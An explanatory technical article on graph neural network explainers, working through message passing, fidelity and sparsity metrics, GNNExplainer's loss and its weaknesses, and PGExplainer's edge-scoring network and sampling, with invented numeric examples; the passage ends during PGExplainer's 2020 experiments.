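# Factual explanation methods for graph neural networks: PGExplainer, its temporal successors, and what they can show about a model's decisions

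## Graph neural networks and what a factual explanation claims

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph has nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its node features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the features record each atom's element. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

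A trained GNN returns a label or a score without giving a reason for it. An explainer is a separate method that takes the trained model (the target model) and one of its predictions, and returns the parts of the input that mattered most to that prediction, by some measure of importance. The target model's weights stay fixed throughout. Factual explainers are the older line of this work, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026). They return a small subgraph that is enough, on its own, to reproduce the prediction. The meaning of "enough" depends on how a GNN uses its edges.

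### One round of message passing

A GNN keeps a vector for every node and updates all of these vectors in rounds, one per layer. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) splits each round into three steps. First, the model computes a message for each edge from the current vectors of the two nodes it connects. Then it aggregates each node's incoming messages into a single vector. Finally, it updates each node's vector using the old value and the aggregate.

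Suppose three nodes in a row, a–b–c, start with the values 2, 0 and 4. Each message is the sender's current value, the aggregation is a sum, and the update adds half that sum to the node's old value. In the first round, b receives 2 from a and 4 from c, so its value becomes 0 + 6/2 = 3. Nodes a and c receive only b's 0, so they stay at 2 and 4. In the second round, b sends 3, and all three values change.

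| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A real model has vectors in place of single numbers, and training sets the weights inside the message and update functions. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the scheme its general form and fitted at least eight existing models into it:

m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over the neighbours w of v

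h′(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here h(v) is the current vector of node v, e(v,w) holds any features of the edge, M is the message function, U is the update function and h′(v) is the new vector. Other aggregations can replace the sum, but they must give the same result whatever order the neighbours come in, because a graph has no natural order of nodes. Bahi points out that an average loses the number of neighbours and a maximum loses everything except the dominant one.

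In this scheme, deleting an edge stops its messages. Without the edge b–c, node b reaches only 1 after the first round, and a ends at 2.5 instead of 3.5. Keeping the edge but multiplying its messages by 0.5 puts a at 3. An edge mask is a set of such multipliers, one for each edge and usually between 0 and 1. Much of what explainers do is choose these multipliers and rerun the target model.

### How far a node's prediction reaches

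Suppose c starts at 10 and everything else stays the same. After one round, a is still 2, because it receives messages only from b, and b's first message contains nothing from c. A one-layer model's prediction at a therefore cannot depend on c. After two rounds, a is 5 instead of 3.5, because the change at c has reached it through b.

The same reasoning covers any graph. After one round a node's vector depends on the node itself and its direct neighbours. Each further round brings in the neighbours' vectors, which have meanwhile taken in their own neighbours, so the reach grows by one edge per round. After L rounds it is the L-hop neighbourhood, meaning every node within L edges. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, name this region, with the message paths inside it, the node's computation graph, and they build their method on the observation that it fixes all the information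 the model uses for that node. An explainer can ignore the rest of the graph, however large. (There is a small wrinkle. The widely used graph convolutional network scales each message by the number of edges at both of its ends, so the edge counts for the outermost nodes have to come from the full graph.)

The part of a graph that can appear in an explanation depends on the task, and three tasks are standard. In node classification, the model assigns a label to each node, such as "fraudulent" to an account, and the explanation must lie within that node's L-hop neighbourhood. In link prediction, the model scores whether an edge joins two nodes, typically by comparing their final vectors, so the explanation can draw on both neighbourhoods. In graph classification, the model labels a whole graph, such as a molecule, after combining all the node vectors into one, a step called readout, so every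 edge is a candidate for the explanation. Ying and colleagues note that an explanation for a single node tends to be one connected piece, because a disconnected edge cannot send anything to the node, whereas an explanation for a whole graph may consist of several pieces.

### Factual and counterfactual explanations

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) defines factual and counterfactual explanations as optimisation problems. A factual explanation is the smallest subgraph on which the target model makes the same prediction as on the full graph. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that makes the model predict something else. The change usually deletes edges or edits node features, but it can also add edges. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) illustrates this with a molecule that a model classifies as mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations), but as non-mutagenic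 after some bonds are removed and others added.

These definitions rely on two properties, sufficiency and necessity, neither of which implies the other. An explanatory subgraph is sufficient if keeping only that subgraph preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it while keeping the rest of the graph changes the prediction.

The factual definition needs the word "smallest". Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, observe that the whole graph is always a sufficient "subgraph" of itself and explains nothing. They illustrate a milder version of this problem with a molecule whose mutagenicity is known to come from nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached. Factual reasoning alone can return the nitrobenzene together with stray edges from other carbon rings, because the extra edges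 don't change the prediction. In practice, factual explainers limit or penalize the subgraph's size, and the user has to choose how strictly.

Sufficiency and necessity are yes-or-no properties of the predicted label. Most papers also report graded versions, under the name of fidelity. Write f for the probability that the target model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then, for one prediction:

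Fid− = f(full graph) − f(explanatory subgraph alone)

Fid+ = f(full graph) − f(full graph without the explanatory subgraph)

A low Fid− indicates sufficiency and a high Fid+ indicates necessity. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) average both over a test set. They also define a coarser variant that counts changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability.

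With the formulas as written, Fid− is negative when the model is more confident about the fragment than about the full graph. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, for example, the search method SubgraphX averaged −0.11 on a dataset of sentences converted into graphs. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) takes absolute differences instead, so the same result would count against the explainer as a deviation of at least 0.11.

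Sparsity measures how small the explanation is, but papers differ on whether a higher value means a smaller explanation. Yuan and colleagues define it by formula as one minus the share of the input that the explanation keeps, so 0.7 means that the explainer discarded 70 percent, and higher is better. Yet in their text they describe it as the fraction of features selected as important, which is the share kept. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses much the same wording. A sparsity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. Fidelity figures are also hard to compare without knowing the sparsity, since a larger subgraph usually preserves a prediction more easily.

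### An invented example: two nitro groups and a ring

In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a classifier gives the probability that a molecule is mutagenic and predicts "mutagenic" if the probability is above 0.5. The molecule has three relevant parts, two nitro groups (A and B) and a carbon ring (R), which is few enough to run the classifier on every combination of them. For the full molecule, the classifier returns 0.95.

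| Parts kept | Output | Fid− | Output with those parts removed | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| A+B | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| A+R | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B+R | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A+B+R | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With only A, the output is 0.90, a drop of only 0.05, and the label stays the same, so A is sufficient. Without A but with the other two parts, the output is 0.91, a drop of 0.04, and the label still doesn't change. A is therefore not necessary, because B supports the same prediction without it.

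Under Kosan and colleagues' definition, A is a correct factual explanation of this prediction, and so is B if the two groups have the same number of bonds. An explainer that returns one subgraph has to pick between them, and a user who learns only that A is sufficient can't tell that an equally good answer exists. The pair A+B is both sufficient and necessary, since the output is 0.94 with the pair alone and 0.10 without it. But the pair is twice the size of A, so a factual explainer that penalizes size may drop half of it. The full molecule has the best Fid− and the best Fid+ in the table, so neither score means much without the size of the subgraph.

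### The model's behaviour, not the world

All the numbers in that table describe the classifier. If a laboratory test found the molecule harmless, the prediction would be wrong, but the explanation "A is sufficient for the output 'mutagenic'" would still be correct, because the classifier returns 0.90 when it receives A alone. An explanation of a mistake may well be the most useful kind, because it identifies the fragment that caused the error.

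In the reverse case, which is easier to miss, an explainer returns exactly the fragment a chemist would circle but misdescribes the model, because the model relied on something else that tends to occur with that fragment. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue for this reason that explanations should be judged against the model's behaviour and not against human-made labels. In two of the field's standard examples, Luo and colleagues present the nitro group as the explanation for mutagenic molecules, and Tan and colleagues treat nitrobenzene as the ground truth. These are good explanations of why a molecule is mutagenic, but they explain why a particular GNN called it mutagenic only if that GNN learned the chemistry, which needs separate evidence. Even on synthetic graphs, where the experimenter wrote the rule that determines the labels, Yuan and colleagues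 describe the rule as only a reasonable approximation to the true explanation, since nobody knows whether the model follows it.

### Why an explainer cannot try every subgraph

Three parts gave eight combinations. An explainer that works with single edges either keeps or drops each one, so a graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs. The molecules in Mutagenicity, a common benchmark of 4,337 molecules, have about 31 bonds on average, based on totals from Kosan and colleagues. A molecule with 31 bonds has roughly 2.1 billion candidates. At a thousand runs of the target model per second, testing them all for one explanation would take about 25 days.

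Capping the size of an explanation makes enumeration practical only for small graphs. There are 169,911 ways to choose five bonds out of 31, few enough for a user to check them all. But the Reddit discussion threads in another benchmark average about 498 edges, and a graph of that size has around 250 billion five-edge subsets. Explainers therefore need an alternative to enumeration, and they fall into families according to which alternative they use.

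Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes, and use that rate as the importance score. They take little compute because they need only one backward pass through the network. Their weakness is that sensitivity is not the same as importance, especially where the output has saturated and barely responds to anything, as Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. The invented molecule looks like such a case. With B in place, removing A lowers the output by only 0.04, and if small changes to A have a similarly faint effect, both nitro groups will receive scores near zero even though removing them together lowers the output by 0.85. Decomposition methods, a related family, pass the final score backwards through the layers and divide it among the inputs.

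Surrogate methods run the target model on many altered copies of the input, fit a simpler model to the results, and explain the simpler model. An ordinary linear fit to the eight rows above gives A and B a weight of 0.435 each and R a weight of 0.02. This ranking is sensible, but the fit predicts 0.70 for A alone, where the classifier returns 0.90, and 1.15 for the full molecule, which is not a valid probability. These errors arise because a sum of separate contributions cannot express that either A or B is enough. Published methods fit their surrogates more carefully. GraphSVX weights its regression, and PGM-Explainer fits a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another. Their explanations still depend on how well the surrogate fits the target model.

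Learned masks and search both feed the target model altered graphs and compare its outputs with the original output, and surveys usually group them as perturbation methods. Instead of choosing among the 2^M possible subsets of a graph's M edges, a learned mask gives each edge an adjustable weight and optimises all the weights together by gradient descent. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both do this. During optimisation, however, the target model runs on graphs with fractional edges, which are not actual subgraphs. Search runs the target model on actual subgraphs and uses the scores so far to decide which to try next. SubgraphX, for example, uses scores based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Search often needs a great many runs of the target model.

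## Learning an edge mask for one prediction: GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a separate edge mask for each prediction it explains. Ying and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2019. Luo and colleagues describe it as the first general explainer for GNNs that doesn't depend on the model's architecture. PGExplainer reuses its objective almost unchanged.

### The procedure

Suppose the prediction to explain is a node's label. The procedure has five steps:

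1. Cut out the node's computation graph.
2. Attach a trainable number to each edge and pass it through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the edge's mask weight. Attach a similar weight to each node feature, shared by all the nodes.
3. Run the frozen target model with the mask applied, and read off the probability it gives to the class it originally predicted.
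4. Compute a loss that rises when this probability falls or the mask grows. Propagate the loss back through the model and adjust the mask slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 to 300 rounds, then discard the edges with low weights and report the rest.

For graph classification, every edge in the graph gets a weight. Step 4 needs gradients through the target model, so the method doesn't work on a model that the user can only query for outputs.

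Multiplying a feature by a small weight changes nothing if the feature's value is already zero, even though that zero may matter to the prediction. In a payment network, for example, a new account's fraud score may depend on its having 0 earlier transfers. GNNExplainer therefore replaces a masked feature with a value drawn at random from the data. If x is the actual value, z the random one and F the feature's weight, the model receives z + (x − z)F, which equals x when F is 1 and z when F is 0.

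### From mutual information to a loss

The loss in step 4 comes from information theory. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With the features left aside, Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph G_s that maximizes

MI(Y, G_s) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_s)

where Y is the label that the model predicts. The first term depends only on the trained model and the full input. Both stay fixed, so H(Y) is the same number for every candidate subgraph, and maximizing the difference means minimizing the second term, which is the model's uncertainty when it receives only G_s.

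This quantity is only loosely "mutual information". Standard mutual information averages over all values of G and cannot be negative, but this formula takes one subgraph at a time and can be negative. In the previous section's invented molecule, the classifier returned 0.95 for the full molecule and 0.90 for nitro group A alone. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 0.20 and 0.33, so A's "mutual information" is −0.13 even though A is sufficient.

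A more serious problem is that entropy is low whenever the classifier is certain, whichever class it favors. With no parts kept, the classifier returned 0.05, and a 5/95 split has the same entropy as a 95/5 split. The empty molecule therefore scores as well as the full one on conditional entropy.

In practice, GNNExplainer replaces conditional entropy with cross-entropy, −log P(ŷ | G_s), where ŷ is the class that the model originally predicted. The cross-entropy is 0.05 for the full molecule, 0.11 for A alone and 3.00 for the empty molecule. Ying and colleagues justify the change by arguing that users tend to ask why the model predicted a certain label, not how confident it was.

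### Replacing 2^M subgraphs with M probabilities

There are still 2^M candidate subgraphs. GNNExplainer treats the explanation as a random graph in which each edge appears independently with its own probability θ. The probability of a subgraph is the product of θ for every edge it contains and 1 − θ for every edge it lacks. Gradient descent can adjust these M probabilities because they vary continuously.

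Treating edges as independent limits what the mask can express. A reviewer of the paper, in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), gave the example of an explanation that is either the path a–b–c or the path a–d–c. Choosing one path at random includes each of the four edges with probability 1/2. But if each edge is instead drawn independently with probability 1/2, the chance of getting one complete path and no other edges is only 1/8.

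The average loss over this random graph still involves all 2^M subgraphs. Ying and colleagues avoid computing it by running the model once on the average graph, in which each edge has its probability as a multiplier. The loss becomes

L(W) = −log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(W))

where A has a 1 for each edge of the computation graph and a 0 elsewhere, W holds the trainable numbers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the edge mask σ(W) is therefore both a probability and a multiplier.

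Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, which compares a function of an average with the average of the function. They claim that if the loss is convex, the loss on the average graph is an upper bound on the average loss. For a convex loss, the inequality actually makes it a lower bound, so reducing it guarantees nothing about the subgraphs that the mask represents. They acknowledge that convexity doesn't hold for neural networks, and rely on their observation that the procedure often finds good explanations in practice.

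The gap can be wide. In an invented example, a node has four neighbours, each of which sends it a message of 1, and the model gives the label "fraudulent" the probability σ(4s − 6), where s is the sum of the incoming messages. This probability is nearly 1 with all four edges, 0.88 with two and 0.12 with one. If every edge has weight 0.5, then s = 2 on the average graph, the model returns 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If each edge is instead kept independently with probability 0.5, the average loss over the sampled subgraphs is 0.96, and five of the sixteen possible subgraphs change the label.

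### The size and entropy penalties

In the four-edge model, cross-entropy keeps falling as s grows, so minimising it alone selects the full graph. (An edge that counts against the prediction would lose weight even without a penalty.) GNNExplainer therefore adds a size penalty, a coefficient times the sum of the mask weights. The coefficient largely determines the size of the explanation. At 0.005, as in the original experiments, the loss in the four-edge model is lowest when the weights add up to about 3.2. At 0.48, it is lowest when they add up to 2.

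But a total weight of 2 can come from two edges with weight 1 or four edges with weight 0.5. Both masks give the same s, the same probability and the same size penalty. The entropy penalty distinguishes them by adding −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) for each edge with weight m, which is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. Before any coefficient is applied, this penalty is 2.77 for the four-edge mask and zero for the two-edge mask. Without it, the optimization can settle on a mask that spreads a little weight over many edges. When the penalty pushes the mask towards two of the four interchangeable edges, the random starting values determine which two, so repeated runs can select different edges. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review of databases and methods, names such variation between runs as a key issue with GNNExplainer.

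It is less clear how much each penalty matters on real tasks. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for results without them, but the published paper contains none. Luo and colleagues later varied both penalties, though in PGExplainer rather than GNNExplainer. Its results on synthetic data stayed competitive without either penalty, except on one dataset where the entropy penalty was important.

### From a soft mask to a reported subgraph

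*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls a mask with values anywhere between 0 and 1 a soft mask, and a mask of only 0s and 1s a hard mask. A threshold converts a soft mask into a hard one. GNNExplainer takes a target size K from the user and uses the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least that size. For a node's prediction, it keeps the connected piece that contains the node. Luo and colleagues instead rank the edges and keep the top K. One NeurIPS reviewer called the threshold arbitrary, and *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, makes the same criticism.

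The optimization evaluates only the soft mask. Suppose the four edges have learned weights of 0.70, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.40. These add up to 2, so the model returns 0.88 and the mask preserves the prediction. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first edge, which lowers the output to 0.12 and changes the label. The three discarded edges each had a low weight, but together they supplied 1.30 of the total of 2.

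*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) gives two further reasons for caution. Any non-zero weight can leak information to the model. GNNs can also be highly sensitive to the number of neighbours a node has, so deleting edges may disturb a model even when their messages were irrelevant.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) compared soft and hard edge removal on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. It removed 90 percent of the edges, guided by the ground-truth explanation, and then fine-tuned the model. Accuracy fell by 28 percent when it deleted the edges from the graph, but by only 10 percent when it kept them with a weight of zero. The result shows that information survives soft removal, but not how much of it a frozen model uses, because fine-tuning lets a model learn from what remains and a frozen model can't.

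Ying and colleagues do not report testing whether the model makes the same prediction on the cut subgraph. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) reports a related test that blanks out unselected node features instead of deleting edges. The test covered 300 nodes for each combination of three citation networks and four GNN architectures. Given only GNNExplainer's explanation, the models kept their predicted class for 58 to 95 percent of the nodes, depending on the combination. With an empty explanation, they kept it for 8 to 50 percent.

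The same experiments cast doubt on the feature masks. Funke and colleagues measure how spread out a mask is by the entropy of its normalized weights, which is largest when all the weights are equal. For Cora, a citation network with 1,433 features, the maximum is log 1,433, or 7.27. GNNExplainer's masks also had an average entropy of 7.27, so they weighted the features almost equally, which makes it hard to pick out important features by applying a threshold.

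One remedy is to run the model on the thresholded graph during optimization, as *Beyond Edge Deletion* does for counterfactual explanations. Because a step function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, the method ignores the threshold when computing gradients. This biases the gradients, but every loss value is computed on an actual subgraph. With GNNExplainer, a user can at least run the target model on the reported subgraph afterward and check whether the predicted label stays the same.

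### The 2019 experiments

The original tests used synthetic graphs with planted motifs, small patterns that determine the node labels and therefore serve as the correct explanations. In BA-Shapes, for example, the motif is a five-node "house", and the model predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside one. The scores below measure how well the importance weights predict which edges belong to the motif, with 1 being perfect.

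| Dataset | Base graph | Motifs | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph of 300 nodes | 80 houses | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs, with node features | houses | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Tree-Cycles | 8-level binary tree | 80 six-node cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 8-level binary tree | 80 three-by-three grids | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

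The attention baseline uses the weights that a graph attention network computes for its own messages. This network had to be trained separately, so the baseline explains a different model from the other two methods. Ying and colleagues report a gain of up to 43.0 percent, which is the relative improvement over attention on Tree-Grid. The gain over the gradient baseline is 31 percent on Tree-Grid and about 5 percent on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. To extract subgraphs from the synthetic data, they set K to the size of the true motif, which is unknown in real applications.

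On real data, the evidence consisted of examples. In the Mutagenicity molecules, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH2 and NO2. In Reddit question-and-answer threads, it highlighted two or three users who each answered many others, and in other threads it highlighted tree-like patterns of reactions to a single topic. These examples match what people know about molecules and threads, but that is weak evidence about what the models used. Luo and colleagues later pointed out that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules.

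### Two costs of explaining one prediction at a time

GNNExplainer can't reuse one node's mask for another, so it has to start again for every prediction. Luo and colleagues give the time complexity of a new explanation as O(T|E|), where |E| is the number of edges and T the number of training rounds. A single explanation is quick, since the computation graphs in the original experiments had fewer than 100 nodes. But at 100 to 300 rounds each, 10,000 explanations take one to three million forward and backward passes through the target model.

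The other drawback is that masks learned separately don't explain the model as a whole. To address this, Ying and colleagues proposed a way to combine explanations. They choose a typical node of a class, align the explanations of other nodes with its explanation, and take the median as a prototype for the class. Aligning graphs is hard when the neighbourhoods differ, and they call for more research on it. Luo and colleagues object that the alignment happens after the explanations are finished, so nothing learned from one prediction can improve the explanation of another.

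Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the drawbacks of optimizing a mask separately for each prediction, using a task where the relevant edges are known. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a GNN decides whether it has more edges of one colour than of another. The trained model got every example right, which requires counting all the edges of both colours. Every edge GNNExplainer selected was relevant, but it found only 16.8 percent of the relevant edges. A single edge of the first colour is enough to reproduce the answer "more", so it is a correct factual explanation, but it badly misrepresents how the model decides, because the model counts the edges of both colours.

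Their own method, GraphMask, has the same weakness when it optimizes a separate mask for each example. That version recovered 26.2 percent of the relevant edges. When they instead trained one small network on many examples to decide which edges to keep, it recovered all the relevant edges, and 98.8 percent of the edges it kept were relevant.

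## One network that explains many predictions: PGExplainer

PGExplainer trains one small network to score edges and uses it to explain any number of predictions by the same target model. Luo and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2020, a year after GNNExplainer. They kept GNNExplainer's objective almost unchanged but replaced the separate masks for each prediction with a shared network. The same change let GraphMask recover all the relevant edges of the coloured stars. PGExplainer explains only edges, and Luo and colleagues leave node features to existing feature-selection methods, which they consider well studied for other neural networks.

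### From node embeddings to edge scores

The target model first runs on the full graph as usual. Its last message-passing layer produces an embedding z for each node, a vector that reflects the features and shape of the node's L-hop neighbourhood.

PGExplainer takes the embeddings as its input. For each edge, it joins the embeddings of the two endpoints end to end and passes them through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. The MLP returns a single number, the edge's score ω:

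ω(i,j) = MLP([z(i); z(j)]) for graph classification

ω(i,j) = MLP([z(i); z(j); z(v)]) for the prediction at node v

The second version includes v's embedding because the same edge may matter to the prediction at one node and not at another. Graph classification makes one prediction for the whole graph, so the embeddings of the edge's two endpoints are enough.

According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the target models in the experiments had embeddings of 20 numbers, so the MLP received 40 numbers for graph tasks and 60 for node tasks. With one hidden layer of 64 units, it had about 2,700 and 4,000 parameters respectively, however large the graph was.

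Once the MLP is trained, explaining a new prediction requires no further optimization. The target model runs once to supply the embeddings, the MLP scores each edge, and the user keeps the k edges with the highest scores. This takes O(|E|) time, where |E| is the number of edges, compared with O(T|E|) for GNNExplainer, which needs T rounds of training for each prediction.

PGExplainer scores every edge with the same function, so two edges whose endpoints have matching embeddings get the same score. In the invented molecule with two nitro groups, A and B, either group is enough for the label "mutagenic". GNNExplainer may keep one group and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on its random starting values. If the target model gives the two groups matching embeddings, PGExplainer must rank both high or both low. Luo and colleagues show a real molecule in which PGExplainer marks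 both NO2 groups, while GNNExplainer marks the carbon rings and part of one NO2 group. A reviewer of their paper suggested that a smaller subset is sufficient for that one molecule, but a shared network may fill in the missing pieces and so give more consistent explanations.

A chemist learns more from A and B together than from A alone. But A alone is the smaller sufficient subgraph, and PGExplainer has no way to select it over B. If the user sets k to the size of one group, the top k edges may even include half of each group.

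### Sampling a soft graph

Like GNNExplainer, PGExplainer treats the explanation as a random graph with independent edges (a Gilbert random graph). Each edge's score ω sets its probability of inclusion, θ = σ(ω), so an edge with ω = 2 is included with probability 0.88. PGExplainer samples graphs and runs the target model on each one, whereas GNNExplainer runs the model once on the average graph.

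Sampling creates a difficulty for gradient descent. A slight change in θ usually leaves a draw at the same 0 or 1, so the loss gives no direction in which to adjust θ. PGExplainer replaces the all-or-nothing draw with a smooth one, from the binary concrete distribution. It picks a random number ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the edge's weight as

ê = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ)

All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on ω. For a given ε, the weight ê is a smooth function of ω, so the gradient can pass through it to the MLP. This is called the reparameterization trick. The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1.

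For an edge with ω = 2 and a draw of ε = 0.3, the two logarithms contribute −0.85, so the sum in the brackets is 1.15. Dividing by a temperature of 5 gives 0.23, and σ(0.23) is 0.56. The table compares this draw with a lower and a higher one.

| ε | ê at τ = 5 | ê at τ = 2 | ê at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

At τ = 0.1, the edge is practically either present or absent, and it is present in 88 percent of draws, matching its probability. At τ = 5, its weight varies around the middle of the range.

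A low temperature produces graphs much closer to actual subgraphs but nearly removes the gradient. The slope of ê with respect to ω is ê(1 − ê)/τ. For the draw with ε = 0.3, this is 0.05 at τ = 5 and 0.12 at τ = 2, but only 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. The *Supplementary Material* gives this optimization difficulty as the reason for using relatively high temperatures. In the experiments, τ falls gradually from 5 to 2 during training.

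Training therefore never comes close to the kind of graph that the user sees, which has the top k edges at full strength and none of the others. Even at the final temperature of 2, an edge with ω = 2 gets a weight above 0.95 in only about 2 percent of draws. An edge with ω = −2, which has a probability of 0.12, still passes on 27 percent of its message in the median draw. GNNExplainer has the same gap between its soft mask and the subgraph it reports, and PGExplainer's sampling at these temperatures doesn't close it.

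Sampling does seem to help in other ways. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, an extended version of the 2020 paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues gradually narrowed the range of ε until it was always 0.5, which removes the randomness. On the MUTAG molecules, the random versions matched the known chemical groups consistently better than the fixed one. On Tree-Cycles, they report that randomness helped only for part of the range.

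One NeurIPS reviewer called the independence assumption quite strong and asked whether it makes PGExplainer work better on some kinds of graph than others, for instance on molecules than on social networks. The reviewer noted that the authors' reply didn't address the point. The shared network can give neighbouring edges similar probabilities, since their embeddings overlap. But each edge is drawn separately, so the network can't represent "either this path or that one".

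### The collective loss

Training adjusts only the MLP's parameters, Ψ. The procedure for graph classification is:

1. Run the frozen target model on every training graph, and store the embeddings and the predicted probabilities.
2. For each graph, score the edges with the MLP and sample K soft graphs.
3. Run the target model on the sampled graphs and compare its outputs with the stored predictions.
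4. Add up the losses over all the training graphs, propagate the total back through the target model to the MLP, and adjust Ψ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 30 times in the original experiments.

For node classification, the procedure first cuts out each node's computation graph and then treats it in the same way. The loss is

L(Ψ) = − Σ Σ Σ P(Y = c | G(i)) log P(Y = c | Ĝ(i,k))

where the sums run over the training instances i, the samples k and the classes c. G(i) is the original input graph and Ĝ(i,k) is a sampled one.

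This is a cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities, whereas GNNExplainer's loss uses only the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. In the invented example, the classifier gave the full molecule a probability of 0.95 of being mutagenic. If a sampled graph also returns 0.95, the loss is 0.20, the lowest possible value. It rises to 0.22 if the sampled graph returns 0.90 and to 0.24 if it returns 0.99. GNNExplainer's loss would instead keep falling as a fragment made the model more confident and the probability approached 1. As written, PGExplainer's objective favors graphs that reproduce the model's original confidence as well as its label.

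To motivate the objective, Luo and colleagues write that an edge is important and belongs in the explanation if removing it dramatically changes the prediction, and that it can otherwise count as irrelevant. This tests whether a single edge is necessary. The loss instead measures whether the explanation is sufficient, because it is computed by running the model only on what the explanation keeps.

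The deletion test and the sufficiency test can disagree in either direction. In the invented molecule, removing either nitro group alone barely lowers the output, so both are close to irrelevant by the deletion test, but an explanation that contains neither would not preserve the prediction. Conversely, a payment model might label an account "legitimate" after the account receives one suspicious transfer and refunds it. Without the refund, the model would label the account "fraudulent", so the refund is important by the deletion test. But if the model also labels the account "legitimate" when both transactions are missing, a sufficient explanation can omit them both, and the size penalty favors doing so.

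### Penalties on size and shape

PGExplainer uses GNNExplainer's size and entropy penalties, with coefficients of 0.05 and 1.0. The paper writes the size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of the scores ω. Taken literally, that formula wouldn't shrink an explanation, because it is lowest when every ω is 0, which gives every edge a probability of 0.5. Luo and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on the edge weights, so they presumably meant to sum those instead.

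They also propose two further penalties. The budget penalty is for users who know the largest explanation they can accept:

R = max(0, Σ ê − B)

With a budget B of 5, weights that add up to 7 incur a penalty of 2, and weights that add up to 4 incur none. Unlike the ordinary size penalty, which applies at every size, this penalty does not favor smaller explanations once they are within the budget.

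The connectivity penalty compares pairs of edges that share a node:

H(ê(i,j), ê(i,k)) = −[(1 − ê(i,j)) log(1 − ê(i,k)) + ê(i,j) log ê(i,k)]

If two adjacent edges both have weight 0.9, the penalty is 0.33. If one has weight 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 2.08. This encourages adjacent edges to enter or leave the explanation together. But any explanation smaller than its connected graph has a border where a selected edge meets an unselected one, and the penalty also discourages that border. A large coefficient could therefore push the mask towards keeping all the edges or none.

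Luo and colleagues left both extra penalties out of their comparisons with other explainers. They tested the connectivity penalty separately, on a version of BA-Shapes with added random edges, where one node's explanation became more connected as the coefficient rose from 0 to 10. The extended paper computes the penalty from the edge probabilities instead of the sampled weights, and also counts the connected pieces in explanations on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. In the case that Luo and colleagues cite, the average fell from 1.62 pieces to 1.50. They call this a 20 percent improvement because the excess over the ideal of one piece fell from 0.62 to 0.50.

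### The 2020 experiments

The experiments used GNNExplainer's four synthetic datasets and two graph classification datasets. One of these two, BA-2motifs, is new and has 1,000 random graphs. Half contain a five-node house and half a five-node cycle, and this motif determines the label. The other is the Mutagenicity benchmark, which Luo and colleagues call MUTAG. They treat the NH2 and NO2 groups as its motifs and score explanations only for the mutagenic molecules, because the others have no known motif. The target models had three layers and reached test accuracies of 0.87 on MUTAG and between 0.93 and 1.00 on the other datasets.

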